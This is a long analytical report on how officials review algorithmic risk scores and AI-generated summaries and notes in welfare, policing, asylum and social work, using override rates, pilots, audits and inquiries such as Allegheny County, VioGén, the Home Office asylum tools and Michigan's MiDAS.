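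Nava's chatbot was also tested in real work. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that 61 caseworkers at six organisations had access to it for 14 weeks. About 65% used it, entering an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. Nava PBC found that some caseworkers forgot about the tool, some felt they already knew the answer, and some feared passing on outdated rules.

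How often caseworkers consult the chatbot affects how much of the benefit measured in the experiment would reach clients. Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40% in relative terms, based on the experiment in which every question came with a suggestion. A caseworker who consults it once a week will gain much less, though if she saves it for questions she cannot answer, she will use it where it helps most and does the least harm.

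The pilot version linked its answers to their sources, unlike the suggestions in the experiment. Caseworkers can use these links to check the answers, whereas the Los Angeles trial took away their means of checking. Gosciak and colleagues are studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate, but they do not seem to have published results yet. Busy caseworkers may not open the links. Only 37% of those in the experiment said that they normally consulted policy manuals at least once a week.

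## How often officials overrode risk scores in real use

Neither benefits trial put staff under the pressure of a backlog. However, years before generative AI reached them, several agencies logged how often staff overrode risk scores from older tools during ordinary work. Staff at Polish job centres changed well under 1% of results, while staff at a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania overrode about a third of the most serious warnings. The Pennsylvania staff may have checked more carefully, but the rates alone cannot prove it.

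### Profiling in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Profile II offered the widest range of programmes. Profile I, for people with the best prospects, offered fewer. Profile III, for those with the worst prospects, offered almost nothing, because job centres rarely ran the special programmes reserved for it. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

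Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) describe how the tool worked in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. The software used the job centre's records to answer eight of the 24 questions, on subjects such as age and education. A counsellor answered the other 16 by interviewing the person and ticking options on a screen. The software gave each answer 0 to 8 points and combined the points into two measures, "distance from the labour market" and readiness to enter it. It then compared the results with fixed cut-offs and recommended a profile.

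Counsellors could choose a different profile but had to type a justification. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a less precise figure, below 4%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it but seldom did.

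### Why counsellors rarely said no

Fieldwork by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suggests that overriding the recommended profile took counsellors time and exposed them to scrutiny. The software displayed a warning that every change was recorded, and the ministry could inspect them all. Counsellors could accept the profile without explanation.

Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A justification that took two minutes to type would have made a five-minute interview 40% longer.

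Counsellors accepted the results even though, in an official evaluation cited by GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, also found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. They attribute this reluctance partly to policy and working conditions, and partly to ways of working around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

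One way counsellors influenced the result was by choosing which answers to enter. A question about obstacles to finding work had 22 options, but homelessness was not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and poor "self-presentation" if she thought it was hygiene. Some counsellors skipped questions when they believed they knew the answer. The unemployed person could not see what the counsellor had ticked and had no right of appeal.

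The log of changed profiles did not record any of this, so 0.58% understates how much counsellors influenced the results. But counsellors who influenced a result were not necessarily checking it. One who guessed an answer to save time could have introduced an error that nobody would review.

There is also little reason to think that counsellors kept the assigned profiles because the profiles were accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the target to 70% and 15%. It had not estimated people's needs or their chances of finding work. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the tool failed basic methodological standards, partly because its data were unreliable and its designers had misapplied a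 psychometric model.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government ended it the following year. The ruling concerned where the law had to specify which personal data job centres could use, so the Tribunal did not determine how many profiles were wrong.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's records are more informative because a fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. If the tool's predicted risk that a child would enter foster care reached 18 out of 20, the software labelled the report a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

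The fault made database queries return zeros for some facts about a family, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports. Most of the differences were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

When the displayed risk score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same score equally often, whether or not it was right. They had evidently noticed something real about the families in the underscored reports, because more than half of the investigations of those reports led the county to offer services, compared with 15%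 of the other investigations in that range.

Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they were only somewhat more sceptical of the false alarms. Below the top range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear correction of overestimates. One possible reason is that staff feared missing an abused child more than investigating a family unnecessarily.

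The tool influenced decisions. Before it was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

A recalculated score is what the tool should have displayed, but it may still have been a poor guide to the danger a child was in. The study therefore measures how well staff coped with a software fault, not how often they made the right decision.

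Besides the score, staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the tool did not take into account. They could also open the county's records and see the family history that the software had miscounted. Many had learned to assess reports before the tool existed.

As people leave, agencies may lose the experience of doing this work without risk scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child abuse hotline made decisions closer to the algorithm's scores than did senior workers who had done the job without it. Following the scores more closely may improve decisions when the scores are good, but it also makes an agency more likely to act on a wrong score.

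De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider what would have happened if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. Staff might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. A generated case summary could also tempt staff to stop checking the records.

### Did overrides make decisions fairer?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined whether staff disagreement with the Allegheny tool changed the racial gap in investigations. They compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The gap between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under that policy and was 9 points in practice.

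After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The figures given here are the corrected ones from that paper.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
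| Staff using the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Staff avoided a disparity that would have arisen if the county had relied on the score alone. The county never did, so "reduce" in the paper's title refers to a comparison with a hypothetical policy. The actual gap was nearly the same as before the county had the tool.

Under that policy, staff would also have investigated more children, about 59% of the Black and white children in the data instead of 47%. This increase does not explain away the result, because investigating only the children labelled mandatory, about a quarter of the total, would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points.

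It is less clear whether staff made more accurate decisions than the score alone would have. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child was later removed from home or reported again within a set period, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. The measure is also hard to interpret because investigating a family affects whether the county removes the child.

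The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 staff. Several said the score ignored the current allegation and was too high for families who had used many public services. One report scored 20, but the caseworker wanted to close it because the child was already in custody. Another scored only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because it combined alleged drug use, young children, past truancy and untreated dental problems. A supervisor said the narrowing of the racial gap was "not the intention".

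In a child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, giving workers access to the algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores.

Even within one office, the override rate depends on how researchers measure it. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors overrode the mandatory label for 21.0% of children, but De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply a rate of 34%. Cheng's team used recalculated scores instead of the displayed ones, covered a longer period and excluded different cases.

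### Disagreement without a second look

Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, relied even less on their risk score, but they did not check it carefully. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings held soon after the county introduced its tool. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. Randomly chosen teams could see the score, but only after their initial discussion.

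A high score changed the decision in just two cases. Caseworkers called scores in the middle of the range useless. When a score conflicted with their judgment, they usually gave reasons to discount it, for example that it put too much weight on old events. Some of these reasons were sound, since the tool did not use the current report. But the researchers never saw caseworkers question a score that matched their judgment. The Dutch police officers similarly put more trust in advice that matched their own.

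Showing the score late kept it from influencing the initial discussion, but it also meant the score had little effect, because the team had already decided. A log of this office's disagreements with the score could look like vigorous oversight even if nobody had rechecked the file to see whether the team or the score was right.

### Spanish police and prisons

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess women who report domestic violence. An officer asks the woman questions, and the software rates her risk of further abuse on a scale that runs up to extreme. Her protection depends on this rating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the rating by hand, but that a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

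Officials gave about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, also reports 95% and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The figure alone doesn't establish this, because officers may often have considered the evidence and agreed with the algorithm.

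What happened to the women is a stronger reason to worry. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 8% of those rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk said they had been harmed again. A judicial review covered 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, and VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. The Spanish government announced an overhaul of the system in January 2025, according to The Star.

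These cases show how much danger a low rating can miss, but not how much of it an attentive officer could have seen. To judge that, investigators would need to know what each woman had told the police and what else was in her file. Comparing the ratings with later violence is also difficult, because women with higher ratings receive more protection, which may prevent the attacks the software predicted.

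Catalan prisons use another tool, RisCanvi, to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff make the final decision about release, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says that their assessments seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Agreeing this often may be reasonable. Carlos Castillo, who has studied RisCanvi, writes in ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza* that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient.

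Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm* is more critical, citing a study of 410 prisoners on temporary release in which 42.7% of those rated at medium or high risk of violence did not reoffend. But a prisoner can be at high risk and still not reoffend, and the study could not include prisoners staff had refused to release.

An override rate also leaves out people without a current score, because staff have no rating to accept or reject. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

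Officials can also agree with a score because they use it to support a decision they would have made anyway. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) describes a risk table that prison authorities call "just another tool" but others consider a "whitewash" for the board that assesses prisoners.

France's public employment service has also used statistical profiling, the subject of *The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool* (Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi, 2024). If staff gradually come to accept a tool, they may override it less often even if its accuracy has not improved.

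### What an agency would need to know

To interpret its override rate, an agency has to sort its outputs into four groups:

| | Official accepts it | Official changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | A: correct acceptance | B: needless change |
| Output is wrong | C: error remains | D: error corrected |

The computer log contains only the column totals, A + C and B + D. These are enough to calculate the override rate but not the share of errors corrected, D ÷ (C + D).

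Suppose three offices each review 1,000 outputs and change 50. The numbers are invented.

| | Good tool, careful staff | Poor tool, deferential staff | Poor tool, staff afraid to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, accepted | 940 | 790 | 790 |
| B: right, changed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C: wrong, accepted | 10 | 160 | 160 |
| D: wrong, changed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of errors corrected | 80% | 20% | 20% |
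| Errors that staff noticed | 40 | 40 | 150 |

An independent check of the outputs would show that the office with the good tool corrects four times as large a share of its errors as the other offices do. It would not show which offices have deferential staff and which have frightened staff, because A, B, C and D are the same for both. Deferential staff may need more time or better training, whereas frightened staff already see most of the errors and need to be able to correct them without getting into trouble.

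To learn whether officials who accepted an output actually agreed with it, the agency has to find out what they thought beforehand. It could interview them in confidence, as researchers did in Poland, or have them record their own view before they see the output. Caseworkers in Allegheny County make a recommendation before they run the tool, so a supervisor can see whether it differs from the score.

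A low override rate does reveal something when the agency also has an estimate of the error rate. Officials cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ share of outputs that are wrong

If 5% of Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors openly corrected at most 12% of the errors, because they changed 0.58% of profiles. If 20% of VioGén's ratings were wrong, officers with a 5% override rate corrected at most a quarter of the errors. Both error rates are hypothetical. Officials might also have corrected no errors at all, because the outputs they changed might all have been right.

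The table is harder to apply to generated text, because one draft can contain several errors and officials often edit for style. The Colorado adjudicators may have done so when they changed 78% of their drafts. An agency should therefore classify each material error separately. If the asylum official corrects a wrong date in the summary but misses the omitted police visit, the date error belongs in D and the omission in C, but the log records only that she changed the summary.

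## Pilots and interviews where officials use generated summaries and notes

An override log records what officials changed, but not how carefully they read the text first. Researchers can ask officials about this in pilots and interviews. In Britain, asylum decision-makers and social workers have described how they use generated text, and most say it helps them. Their accounts are much weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because they cannot report errors they did not notice.

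### The asylum pilots

The Home Office built its summarising tool to help decision-makers understand a claim quickly or refresh their memory of it. The person who decides a claim may not have interviewed the claimant. The second tool, policy search, is a chat window where a decision-maker might ask whether gay men face violence in a particular country. It finds and summarises the relevant parts of the department's country policy notes.

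The Home Office tested each tool in two offices in 2024.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October | October to December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
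| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |

The 23 minutes saved was 32% of the time that staff without the tool spent reviewing a transcript. This implies averages of about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The policy search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while staff wrote the decision.

These estimates are rough. The Home Office chose the offices because they were available, and participants reported their own times. In the summary pilot, participants logged only about three cases each per eight-week phase, so they may have left out many others. The evaluation also does not report how busy staff were, so it does not show how they would use the summaries under a heavy caseload.

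### Specialists removed the bad summaries first

Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They withdrew 9% because the summaries were inaccurate or missing information, and staff handled those claims in the usual way. This protected the claimants, whose cases were real, but it also meant the pilot could not test whether decision-makers would have caught these errors.

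If the 334 logged cases were only those that still had summaries, the specialists withdrew about 33 summaries. The Home Office could have given those summaries to decision-makers in an exercise using closed claims and counted how many of the faults they found. This small test would have produced a detection rate.

Removing these cases may also have exaggerated the time saving. If the model failed most often on long or confusing interviews, the cases left in the test group were easier than those in the comparison group, and staff would have read them faster even without a summary.

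The Home Office had a sample of decisions from both groups assessed for quality. Assessors upheld a similar share in each group and attributed none of the failures to the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the evaluation does not give the sample size, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the assessors could have missed. Also, the summaries behind these decisions had already passed the specialists' check.

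Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the British digital rights group commissioned from barristers, calls this assessment inadequate. According to the opinion, the Home Office compared only how often each group reached the same outcome. That seems to be a misreading, since the assessors judged the quality of decisions. But the opinion also proposes a better measure, which is how far the tools identified or missed the facts that mattered to each claim.

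The Home Office interviewed 11 staff to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. According to the evaluation, summaries could not have done so because the tool does not replace any stage of the process. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the evaluation's other findings. Users said the summary oriented them to the basis of the claim, and 77% of survey respondents said it helped them understand the case quickly. A summary that shapes an official's first understanding of a claim can influence the decision even if the official then reads everything else.

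In the evaluation, 23% of users were also not fully confident in the summaries. If this figure comes from the survey, it represents six people. Specialists had already approved the summaries these users doubted, so their caution may have been unnecessary, but it may equally have been appropriate, since the tool had failed in 9% of cases.

### Where the 23 minutes came from

The Home Office says that the summaries save time and that decision-makers still read all the evidence. Open Rights Group's legal opinion questions whether both can be true. It argues that the tool would hardly save any time if staff had to read the whole transcript to confirm each summary, so they are probably relying on the summaries to a material extent. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), Illingworth similarly argues that a summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the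 record.

A decision-maker may read a transcript, take notes, and return to the transcript days later when she writes the decision. A more innocent explanation is that a summary could replace the notes and the second reading, but not the first. Users described the summary as a refresher, and the Home Office says the tool is meant to speed up "(re)familiarisation".

The average times are compatible with either explanation. Assuming 250 words a page and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 50-page transcript would take about 52 minutes to read. Since 50 pages is towards the long end, this suggests that 49 minutes is long enough to read most transcripts once. But the average could also be 49 minutes if some staff read every page and others skipped most of them.

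If the summary omits the claimant's visit to the police, a decision-maker who reads the whole transcript once will still find it on page 37. One who uses the summary to choose which pages to read may miss it, and that could decide her case. The Home Office would have needed to record how staff used the transcript, or test them on its contents, to know which way they were working.

The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple. Some interviewees said they saved hardly any time as a result, which suggests they were going back to the transcript to find or check things. References would make this much quicker, but they would not reveal omissions.

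The legal opinion suggests a tool that indexes the transcript instead of summarising it, for example by listing the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. An index could also miss a paragraph, but no one could use it without opening the transcript.

The policy search tool is easier to check. Users said it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, although the legal opinion had assumed it gave no references. In the survey, 79% of respondents were confident that its answers accurately represented the country notes, and 5% (two people) were not. These figures measure trust, and the evaluation does not report how many answers were wrong.

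### Summaries in live use

All asylum decision-makers have had the policy search tool since July 2025. The summarising tool went live on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, Norris had answered a parliamentary question about error rates by citing the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. The 9% were faulty summaries that specialists had intercepted before anyone used them. In live use, specialists check only a sample, so most faulty summaries now go straight to the decision-maker.

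Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* made the first figures from live use public in October 2026. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its figures come from ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model well behind current ones.

Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries. According to Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Specialists review a summary again if it fails or someone flags it. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of 56 summaries failed this second review. Those 30 are 15% of the original sample, a safer estimate than 22% because it counts only summaries that failed the second review. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between 11% and 20%.

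Open Rights Group points out that both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%. The standards differed, though. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In live use, Illingworth explains, a summary fails if the specialist finds it unhelpful for getting to know the case or gives it a low score for consistency with the facts. The specialist also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not fail it. A summary that omitted the police visit could therefore pass if the rest was correct and the specialist still found it useful.

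Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of summaries. That percentage assumes about 70,000 summaries in four months, based on the number of cases the department handles. This may be much too high, since only 62,171 cases were awaiting a first decision in September 2025. A random sample of 203 is still large enough to estimate the error rate roughly. The more serious problem is that checking a sample does not protect claimants whose summaries are outside it, and they depend on the decision-maker to notice any errors.

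Decision-makers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If they used 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, they would have reported fewer than one in 200 of the 1,500 faulty summaries. They may have noticed many more, because a busy person who spots an error will often work around it instead of reporting it. Either way, the Home Office cannot use the inbox to learn how often the tool fails.

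The policy search tool now gets less scrutiny than it did. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but in August his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped.

The tools have not visibly sped up the asylum system. Open Rights Group calculates that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims also affect these figures, so they do not show that the tools slowed anyone down. Changes in those factors could easily hide a saving of 23 minutes per case.

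### What decision-makers have to check

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, states that caseworkers do not have to check AI output against the original source. This and Norris's statement in April that decision-makers must read all the evidence may both be right, because a decision-maker can read the whole transcript without comparing the summary with it. If she reads it carefully, she will learn about the police visit anyway, and its omission from the summary will do little harm. The harm depends on whether she does read it when she is behind on her cases.

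The legal opinion, which came out in March, before Norris's statement, found no clear guidance telling decision-makers to consider all the original material. Norris's answer meets that objection, at least on paper. It does not address the opinion's other objection, that it had identified no technical measure to stop someone from using the summary alone. The opinion warned that this could happen by default "as time-stressed Decision-Makers work through a case load".

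Norris pointed to the department's quality checks, which assess whether the decision-maker considered all the documents submitted to support a claim. An assessor can see whether a decision letter discusses a document, but not how closely the decision-maker read it. Illingworth adds that these routine checks do not cover the AI summary.

The claimant would be the best person to spot an omission, but she never sees the summary. She can obtain the transcript and audio recording of her interview and correct the record. Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants that it has used AI on their claims. The legal opinion, which a campaign group commissioned, argues that fairness requires the department to tell claimants and show them the summary, and that its failure to do so is probably unlawful, though a court might disagree. Showing claimants the summary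 would add a reader with a strong reason to check it, but many claimants would need a translation or a lawyer's help.

The UK borders inspector may examine the Home Office's AI asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics. The inspector had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one tool varied. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions, and that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations.

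### AI notes in social work

A social worker checking an AI note has an advantage over an asylum decision-maker using a summary, because she took part in the conversation and can compare the draft with her memory of it. But she may remember less than she used to if she stopped taking notes because the tool was recording.

These tools record a conversation, transcribe it, and turn the transcript into a document such as a case note or an assessment. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, some produce documents formatted for an agency's existing systems. The same page quotes Keir Starmer's claim, as prime minister, that AI tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork.

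The institute, a British research body, published *Scribe and Prejudice?*, its study of these tools, in February 2026. CASCAIDr (2026) reports that the fieldwork ran from spring to autumn 2025 and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, presented the results at a webinar, which CELCIS published as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Most of the team's 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with managers and outside experts.

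In an article also called *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Parker, an associate director at the institute, describes the social workers as overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Some told the researchers that the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, while others reported saving two or three minutes at a time. Several could now work normal hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type, and one used the time she saved to message children about their day at school. The sample may overstate the tools' popularity, since people who dislike a tool are less likely to have used it, but these benefits are specific and valuable.

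In a South Korean trial described in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI note-taker to four social workers who visited older people at home. After two weeks, the social workers said the notes also included information they had missed during their interviews.

The British interviewees had also found serious errors. One social worker's draft described symptoms of suicidal ideation in someone who had not discussed anything of the kind. Other drafts got names wrong, or focused on the weather and the family's pets instead of the parental arguments distressing a child. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

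In Bruff's account, the social worker noticed the invented reference to suicidal ideation and removed it before the note reached the council's system. The Christian charity CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) changes the example in retelling it, saying that erroneous warnings of this kind have appeared in official records. Bruff's account shows that review can work, at least when the error is this obvious and the reviewer was present for the conversation.

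### From two minutes to several hours

Some interviewees checked each document line by line, and a few took so long that they saved no time. Others took about two minutes to look for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system, while Parker reports that some people spent hours. Nobody had told them how much checking was enough, and the researchers found little agreement on what a meaningful check would involve.

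Two minutes may be enough for a social worker to read a finished note, but not to compare it with the transcript. People speak at perhaps 150 words a minute, so an hour's visit produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which would take almost 40 minutes to read. In two minutes, she can read about 480 words. She will probably notice an invented suicide risk, because it would surprise her, but she is less likely to notice that the note has left out a remark she had half forgotten.

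The interviewees were confident that they caught AI errors, so none said that any had got into their own records. Yet some had seen what looked like AI errors in the records of colleagues, who were presumably confident too. Some of these mistakes may have been human, and the researchers did not measure how common they were, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how well they check. The Home Office used such accounts to conclude that its decision-makers were not over-reliant.

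Councils leave responsibility for errors with the social worker. Rowley, in *Scribe and Prejudice*, quotes the institute's finding that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools but disagree widely about the tools' reliability. Bruff says they accept this duty as part of their professional ethics. However, they do not control the underlying model, and the guidance they get depends on where they work. Some councils ban the tools for statutory work, and some police forces that doubt the tools' accuracy ban them from joint meetings.

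Few councils could say whether this arrangement works. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". Bruff explains that councils often buy the tools to cope with staff and money shortages, so they measure the hours saved. Many cannot afford to study the quality of the records as well. Parker warns that saving time is safe only if social workers can spend some of that time on checking. Most interviewees could still decide how to use the time, but one team leader thought larger caseloads might eventually absorb it.

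Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council in Scotland, has chosen not to use the time saved to give social workers more cases. Its social work director, Stephen Morgan, told the same webinar that staff had been averaging nine unpaid hours a week and spending a third of their time on administration. The council first tried the tool Magic Notes in an adult protection team with many vacancies, where it reportedly saved up to nine hours a week. Morgan has since trained 1,100 staff, about 300 of whom use the tool regularly. He knows of other areas that have increased caseloads, but says his own social workers are already too busy.

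Morgan requires staff to edit every note. This makes them take ownership of the text, but the council's override rate will be close to 100% whether or not staff find any errors. Managers also check that records are personal to each family and do not look AI-written. A note can pass that check and still be wrong, and removing the signs of AI could make later readers less careful.

Being told that someone has checked an AI summary matters to the public. At the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment with carers in England, who each read one of three versions of a care assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool wrote a summary, and only one of these mentioned that the social worker had checked it. Participants who read the version that didn't mention a check rated the process much lower on almost every measure. The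 version with a check scored higher than handwritten notes on some measures, such as transparency, and lower on others, such as privacy. Participants who read that version had no way of knowing how long the social worker had spent checking the summary.

### A bias no single case reveals

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, found gender bias in care summaries written by Google's Gemma that a social worker would probably miss even when checking every line. He compared summaries of paired records that differed only in the person's gender. In one pair, the man's summary said he went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". In another, the summaries described the man as having a "complex medical history" and the woman as "living alone in a town house".

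Each of the women's summaries could be accurate on its own. Rickman searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one, so the gap between the men's and women's summaries came mainly from what Gemma left out of the women's. A social worker who compared a woman's summary with her record might restore the missing diagnoses, but would have no reason to suspect that the model would have included them for a man.

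The differences were also too small to notice in everyday work. Gemma used the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Rickman generated 3,702 summaries for each gender, six of different lengths for each version of the 617 records, so the word appeared about once in every 22 summaries of men and once in every 35 of women. By a standard sample-size calculation, a social worker would need to read roughly 2,000 summaries for each gender to have a good chance of detecting that gap. Even then, she could not tell whether the model was biased or the men on her caseload were in worse health.

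This bias does not affect every council. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) says that over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but does not say how many use Gemma rather than a model that showed no such bias, such as Llama 3. Both were small models from 2024, and the records were short written descriptions from one London borough, not recordings of visits. Rickman did not study whether the wording changed anyone's care. He expects face-to-face assessments to correct some of the false impressions, but thinks it is optimistic to assume they would correct them all.

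A council can test for this kind of bias as Rickman did, by running the same record through the model twice with one detail changed. The Home Office could do the same with nationality. In its pilot, it found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality but had too few cases to test fully for differences between other groups.

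## Audits and inquiries where review was nominal

Override logs and officials' own accounts omit errors that nobody noticed. Investigators in an inquiry can reopen the files, make officials testify, and read the emails in which managers decided how much checking to pay for. But governments usually order inquiries after scandals, and rarely into offices where review worked, so inquiries can explain how review failed in one scheme but not how often it fails in general.

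Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) write in *Rethinking the Loop* that people who oversee AI in public benefits need relevant information, time to analyse a decision, and the power to overturn it. In the worst scandals, reviewers lacked at least one of these, or there was no reviewer. Schemes without reviewers involved no rubber-stamping, so they are poor evidence of how well people review.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

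In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. Its designers meant it to operate without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described the procedure as claimants alleged it. The software compared claims with employers' records and spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore seem to have hidden wages. The software then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person did not answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud. The state could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

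Anyone who compared the payslips with the claim dates could have seen the mistake, but in most of the Michigan cases nobody at the agency looked. Those cases had no human review, so they are not examples of rubber-stamping.

Staff later re-examined 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, and by December 2016 they had concluded that 93% were wrong. Michigan Public (2016) quotes Sander Levin, a member of Congress, who called the use of a fully automated system "completely reckless" and wanted the state to review every case. The agency went on to review about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. It reversed about 47.5% of those it reached in early 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

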